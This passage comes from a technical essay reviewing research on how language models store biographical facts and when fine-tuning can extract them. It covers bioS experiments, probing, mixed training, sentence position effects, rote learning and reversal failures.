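Translation also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text by translating it from English to French, accuracy rose to about 40%.

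### Attempts to rescue bioS single

The low score for bioS single could have a simpler cause than chained storage, such as a small model or badly chosen fine-tuning settings. To check, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 682 million parameters, or around 6,800 per person, for 200,000 steps, which is about 1,350 passes through the biographies. They tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay for full fine-tuning. For LoRA, they varied the rank of the update from 2 to 32 in the attention matrices and from 0 to 128 in the embedding layer.

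No setting produced good answers about the second half of the people, on either bioS or bioR. Full fine-tuning reached near-perfect accuracy on the people whose questions were in the training data, so the model could learn the format and memorize answers, but it couldn't produce answers that had appeared only in biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li found similar results in later work with a billion parameters and 20 million people.

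It makes sense that extra passes don't help, because a chain that already predicts Anya's employer leaves very little error for training to correct.

In the abstract, Allen-Zhu and Li write that accuracy without rewriting can be 0%, which seems to conflict with the 9.7% average. The scores for individual attributes, most of which appear in the companion *Physics of Language Models* paper on knowledge manipulation, explain the difference:

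| Attribute | Guessing | bioS single after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | under 0.01% | 33% |
| Birth city | 0.5% | about 4% |
| University | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Major | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Company | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Company city | 13.7% | 13.8% |

The figure for birth city can be calculated from the 9.7% average and the other five scores. Guessing would give accuracies of 1.0% for major, 0.4% for company and 13.7% for company city, and the fine-tuned model did only slightly better.

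Birth date and company city together contribute four-fifths of the average. The remaining four attributes average just under 3%. So "0%" is a fair, rounded-down description of most attributes, but it is wrong for birth date.

### Rewriting, storage and extraction

Allen-Zhu and Li summarize their findings by connecting three conditions with two-way arrows: the pretraining text includes rewriting, the model stores nearly every attribute on the person's name, and extraction succeeds after fine-tuning. Each condition should therefore be both necessary and sufficient for the others.

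Rewriting a biography doesn't always help a model store facts in a form it can use to answer questions. Shuffling the sentences once lowered QA accuracy, and after rewording alone, a probe could barely read the company from the person's name. Rewriting a person's own biography isn't necessary either, because varied biographies of celebrities made other people's attributes easier to extract.

A smaller change can also produce much of the improvement. Allen-Zhu and Li kept one entry per person, with the facts in their original order and wording, but used the full name in every sentence. QA accuracy rose from 1.1% to 50.5% for the company and from 2.3% to 63.0% for the university. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the text makes the name a convenient cue for each attribute, and rewriting is one way to do that.

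The evidence for a connection between storage and extraction is stronger. The table compares the first-position P-probe's accuracy at predicting the first token of the company's name with QA accuracy for the full name.

| Pretraining text | P-probe | QA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One entry, fixed order (bioS single) | about 2% | 1.1% |
| Five reworded entries, fixed order | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| One entry, shuffled once | 21.4% | 3.5% |
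| Two reworded entries, each shuffled | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| The same six sentences in five shuffled orders | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Five reworded entries, fixed order, full name in every sentence | 98.1% | 91.9% |
| Five reworded entries, each shuffled | 99.9% | 95.1% |

Apart from the entries shuffled once, the two measures rise together. Allen-Zhu and Li found an even closer match with Q-probing. They conclude that storing facts directly on the name is crucial for extracting them, and that fine-tuning may not be able to fix a model that doesn't store them this way.

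This evidence is a correlation across models trained on different text. More varied text could improve a model in several ways and raise both scores without one causing the other. A comparison within a single model reduces this worry. In the model trained on five shuffled orders, the P-probe predicted the company with 97.0% accuracy and the major with 72.5%, while QA accuracy was 90.5% for the company and 64.9% for the major. The network, the people and the amount of training are the same for both attributes, so the model's general quality can't explain the gap. The difficulty of choosing an answer can't explain it either, since there are 263 companies and only 100 majors.

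The similarity between Q-probing and QA fine-tuning helps explain why their accuracies match. Both supply a name without a biography, train on half of the people, test on the other half, and adapt the embedding layer. Q-probing is close to a question-answering test in which a classifier picks the answer. The match still shows that the failures on bioS single don't come from trouble writing out an answer or from fine-tuning damage to the network, since the Q-probe doesn't write answers and its transformer layers stay frozen.

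Testing for causation would require an intervention, such as removing the information about Anya's employer from the hidden states at her name and checking whether the model stops answering questions about where she works but still answers others about her.

### The birth date in bioS single

The birth date is the hardest case for the claim that storing a fact on the name is enough for the model to answer questions about it. P-probing always finds the birth month at the first position, but the fine-tuned model answers only a third of the birth-date questions correctly.

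Part of the gap could come from the scoring, because the probe predicts only the month, while a correct answer also needs the day and year. A model that always gave the right month but had a 57% chance of getting each of the other two right would score about 33%.

The other suspect is the phrase before the date, which the probe's input includes and the question lacks.

Rewording the entries helps to separate these explanations, because the date still comes first but the phrase varies. With five reworded entries, QA accuracy averages 41% over six attributes, for a total of 246 percentage points. University, major, company and company city contribute about 98, leaving roughly 148 for birth date and birth city. Neither can exceed 100%, so even allowing for rounding, birth-date accuracy must have been at least about 45%. It was probably much higher. If birth-city accuracy was close to the first-position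 probe's 44.6%, accuracy for the full birth date was close to 100%.

Based on that estimate, the phrase is more likely to be the main cause. The probe found the month with 100% accuracy in both models. Answers also required a day and a year, but varying the phrase apparently made most of the full dates extractable.

The model trained on entries shuffled once has the same problem with every attribute. The P-probe seems to find the company for the one in six people whose company sentence comes first, but QA accuracy for the company is only 3.5%. Even if all the correct answers beyond guessing were about these people, the model would have answered only about 19% of the questions about them. An attribute can come right after the name in every pass through the data and still be hard to extract if it is always introduced the same way.

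Fine-tuning itself could also be responsible. Ghosal and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning on well-known and obscure facts, analyzed a one-layer transformer that reads a subject and a question token and predicts an answer. They define the salience of a fact as

S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

where φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and the answer, and W is the matrix that determines what attention takes from each token. The question token never appears in pretraining, so the model can retrieve the answer only through what it has associated with the subject. Salience is therefore close to a formula for name-linked storage, and it comes in degrees.

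The answer also depends on attention. In their construction, the model answers incorrectly if the share of attention on the subject is d/S or less, where S is the fact's salience and d is a constant. Doubling the salience therefore halves this threshold. Fine-tuning on facts with low salience shifts attention from the subject toward the words that signal the type of question. In their experiments with large models, fine-tuning on the better-known half of the facts beat fine-tuning on the other half by 7%, 6% and 4% on three sets of questions.

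In the bioS single experiment, five of the six fine-tuning questions were about attributes that the model had barely linked to names. Training on them could have taught it to rely less on the name in every question, including the one about the birth date. Rewording would then have helped by making those other attributes stand out more. This account and the one based on the missing phrase both predict better birth-date answers after rewording. Fine-tuning the bioS single model on birth-date questions alone would help distinguish the two accounts, since accuracy that stayed near 33% would rule out the other questions as the cause.

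### Mixing questions into pretraining

The supposed equivalence applies to models that learn the biographies first and the questions later. Allen-Zhu and Li tried mixed training, in which a model starts from random parameters and trains on everyone's biographies together with questions about half of the people. Without any rewriting, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half on bioS single and 77.7% on bioR single.

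Questions made up four-fifths of these models' training text. Models trained with a smaller share of questions were less accurate, especially when the biographies had little variety. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of the tokens in Llama's pretraining data came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

The training curves suggest that mixed training works in stages. The model first became more accurate on the questions in its training data. It then learned the biographies of the people in those questions, and later the biographies of everyone else. Finally, it began to answer questions about people who had not appeared in the training questions. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies past exams before turning to the textbook.

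A question and its answer contain a name and an attribute with no other biography text between them, so the model can't rely on a chain to answer questions about the first half. Once it has learned to retrieve 50,000 people's attributes from their names, it may do the same for the rest. The celebrity biographies seem to have worked similarly.

*Physics of Language Models* probed only models pretrained on biographies alone, so its probes don't show whether, under mixed training, the attributes of people in the second half also end up on their names. Q-probing a mixed-trained model on those people would show whether they do in bioS.

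The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared the two schedules when fine-tuning pretrained models on biographies of invented people. The models stored the biographies under both schedules, but those given mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about the held-out people.

Zhang and colleagues then compared a model's hidden states for the same fact in a biography and in a question. They measured how similar the states were along the directions relevant to recall, and found that recall usually failed when the similarity was below a threshold. For occupation, 76% of the held-out people were above the threshold in a Llama model after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. This fits their finding that the name and the relation together recover more of an attribute after mixed training.

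The researchers describe part of their analysis as causal evidence that inconsistent hidden states make recall fail. They trained a linear readout on questions, and it worked well on hidden states from biographies but poorly on those from questions. That locates the failure before the readout, but they didn't alter a hidden state in a running model to see whether its answer changed. The models had also learned English before they encountered any of the invented people, so the result may not hold for a model trained from random parameters.

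### Facts in later sentences

Mixing questions into training doesn't always remove the effect of a fixed order. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, fine-tuned Llama-2 chat models on a mix of new documents and questions about some of them. One dataset contained biographies of 3,000 invented people, with nine attributes in a fixed order. Every biography used the same sentence templates, so the wording couldn't help identify anyone.

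The researchers moved the birthday sentence to later positions and trained a separate model for each position. Accuracy on questions about birthdays fell substantially as the sentence moved back. Moving a single sentence in Wikipedia summaries of films released in 2023 had the same effect. The fact and the question stayed the same, so the position must have caused the drop.

In the unaltered film summaries, the share of exactly correct answers also dropped sharply after the first sentence:

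| Model | First sentence | Later sentences | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 40.9% | 6.3–11.7% | 14.9% |
| 7 billion, with random token replacement | 60.1% | 21.3–26.9% | 30.4% |
| 70 billion | 65.3% | 22.5–27.8% | 31.7% |
| 70 billion, with random token replacement | 70.8% | 36.0–48.8% | 46.2% |

Saito and colleagues point out that some of this drop may occur because later sentences contain harder facts, since first sentences tend to give simple information such as who made the film. The experiments with the moved sentence don't have this problem.

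Perplexity measurements also give evidence of chained storage. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a text, and a value of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty. On the complete training documents, perplexity was almost exactly 1.00 wherever the moved sentence stood. But when the researchers measured it on that sentence without the ones that had preceded it in training, perplexity was higher the later the sentence had appeared. The models had therefore memorized the sentence partly as a continuation of the ones before it.

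The researchers used random token replacement to reduce this dependence. During training, they replaced some input tokens with random ones but still required the model to predict the original text. An earlier attribute then becomes an unreliable cue, much as it does when sentences change order. The method doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy. Training for twice as long without it helped mainly with the first sentence, as also happened when Allen-Zhu and Li trained for 1,350 passes.

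Saito and colleagues didn't probe their models for name-linked storage, but their results are what we would expect if chaining also occurs in larger pretrained models. The reason mixed training worked so much better for Allen-Zhu and Li is less clear. Their models started from random parameters, trained on 100,000 people and spent most of their training on questions, and any of these differences could matter.

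### Facts learned by rote

A model that has seen a fact repeated in only one wording can still learn to retrieve it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught language models fictional facts in one rigid format, then made those facts extractable with very little fine-tuning.

Each training example consisted of a subject, a meaningless key token and an object. For example, the fact that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross was written as "Gene Finley", the key token and "Cody Ross". The 100 facts about mothers shared one key token, and each of four other relations, such as authors and capitals, had its own. After training the model for 20 passes on these examples, the researchers fine-tuned it for one pass on half of each relation's facts, this time with a meaningful prompt, such as a question about someone's mother.

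For the other half of the facts, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average probability for the correct object after that prompt rose from 0.18 to 0.79. On the author facts, fine-tuning on a single example gave 100% accuracy with the wording used in fine-tuning and about 75% with new wordings. Accuracy was higher when the first stage repeated the facts more often. After fine-tuning on half of the author facts, models trained on them only three times in the first stage got 38% right, compared with 100% for models trained on them 20 times.

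Wu and colleagues' results fit the idea that extraction depends on name-linked storage, although they look like a counterexample to the claim that fine-tuning can't rescue facts learned from one wording. The only text before "Cody Ross" is Gene Finley's name and a token that is the same for everyone, so the model can't rely on chaining and has to use the name. The key token plays the role of the relation in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and fine-tuning only has to teach the model that a question about mothers means the same thing. The results also show that varied wording isn't the only way to get name-linked storage.

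When given the name without the key token, the model assigned the correct object a probability near zero, which seems to be evidence to the contrary. Wu and colleagues infer that the memory depends on the key token. However, the key token always came right after the name in training, so a well-trained model should predict that token next, whatever else its hidden state contains. A linear probe could show whether the object is already readable at the name.

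A more serious difficulty comes from a control experiment in which the researchers removed the key token and trained the model on subject–object pairs alone. The object comes directly after the name in these pairs, so successful memorization is name-linked by definition, but the model still couldn't generalize to meaningful prompts. Storage on the name may therefore be insufficient unless the model has also learned to treat the object as the value of some relation, which fine-tuning can then connect to the words of a question.

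The tests differ from those on bioS in scale and scoring. Wu and colleagues used 100 facts per relation and models that already understood English. They counted an answer as correct if the object appeared anywhere in 50 tokens of output, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li required an exact match. The rise in probability doesn't depend on this lenient scoring, so the scoring can't explain the main result.

### Reciting the biography before answering

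A model with chained storage could in principle answer a question about Anya's employer by writing out her biography until it reached "Meta Platforms". But in the bioS fine-tuning examples, the answer came immediately after the question, so fine-tuning did not train the model to recite first. *Physics of Language Models* does not include a version where the model recites before answering.

There are reasons to think recitation would work. Writing the company first helped models give its city, and Saito and colleagues' results suggest that the last step, answering from the recited text, would be easy for a capable model. With the relevant film summary in the prompt, Llama-2 7B answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, as judged by ChatGPT, compared with 50.8% for their best fine-tuned model without the summary. A correct recitation would give the model the same kind of text.

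However, the model would have to correctly supply the text before each attribute itself, starting with the phrase after Anya's name. A wrong phrase or birth date could lead it to someone else's employer. If the model produced the opening phrase correctly and then had a 99% chance of getting each attribute right, it would get through all five attributes up to the company about 95% of the time.

To test this, researchers could fine-tune the bioS single model to write out a person's full biography at the start of each answer, using the first half of the people, and then ask it about the second half. High accuracy would mean that chained storage prevents only immediate answers, so Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that fine-tuning can't extract such facts would need that qualification.

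### Limits of name-linked storage

A model that can give all of Anya's attributes from her name may still be unable to do much with them. In the companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li took models pretrained on rewritten biographies and fine-tuned them on new tasks, splitting the people as before.

One task was to give two attributes in the same answer. Models had trouble giving a company's city before the company itself when the company had always come first in pretraining. With five reworded and shuffled entries per person, accuracy was nearly perfect.

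Classification was harder. To say whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month, a model has to retrieve October and recognize that 10 is even. The models could already state everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy, and Allen-Zhu and Li gave them 25,000 training examples, which should be more than enough for learning to sort 12 months into two groups. The models still failed unless they wrote down the month before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. Training on examples with the month written out didn't improve the answers that skipped this step.

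Comparisons had the same weakness. Accuracy in ranking two people's attributes, with 100 possible values, was barely above chance even after 2.5 million examples.

If a classifier can read "October" from a hidden state, that state also contains the information needed to tell whether the month is odd or even. The fine-tuned model apparently can't use that information within a single prediction, although it can write "October" and then use the word. A successful probe on the name is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can state a fact, but only weak evidence that it can reason with the fact without writing it first.

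Allen-Zhu and Li found similar limits in commercial models. In the conference version of the companion paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), they tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on celebrities with Wikipedia pages. It gave the correct birth date for 99% of 4,779 people, but was right only 50.7% of the time when asked to answer yes or no to whether someone was born in an even month. Asked which of two people was born earlier, it was right 81.6% of the time over all pairs, and 52.3% when both were born between 1900 and 1910. They still found individual examples of these failures in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B in October 2024. A model can avoid the problem by writing out its reasoning first, as GPT-4 did when it stated the birth dates before answering.

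Writing out the steps doesn't help with the last task, finding a person from their attributes. One such question is who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The models' accuracy on these questions was nearly 0%, regardless of model size or training method, unless the pretraining data gave the attributes before the name. GPT-4 named the right celebrity 42% of the time when given a birth date, birthplace and occupation.

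The rewriting that makes attributes extractable doesn't help the model identify a person from her attributes. However a program shuffles or rewords Anya's sentences, her name comes at the start, so the model never has to work out who she is from the details that follow. This is true even of the versions that repeat her full name, because by the second sentence the model can copy it from the first. The model also can't recite the biography before answering, because it doesn't yet know whose biography it needs.

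Allen-Zhu and Li suggest rewriting some documents so that the name comes after the facts. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a remedy might also be possible after memorization. They had a Qwen model memorize facts about mothers in one direction, then trained it on reversed versions of only some of those facts. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0 to 26%, compared with 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Their test had only 100 facts to choose from, though, which is much easier than picking one person out of 100,000.
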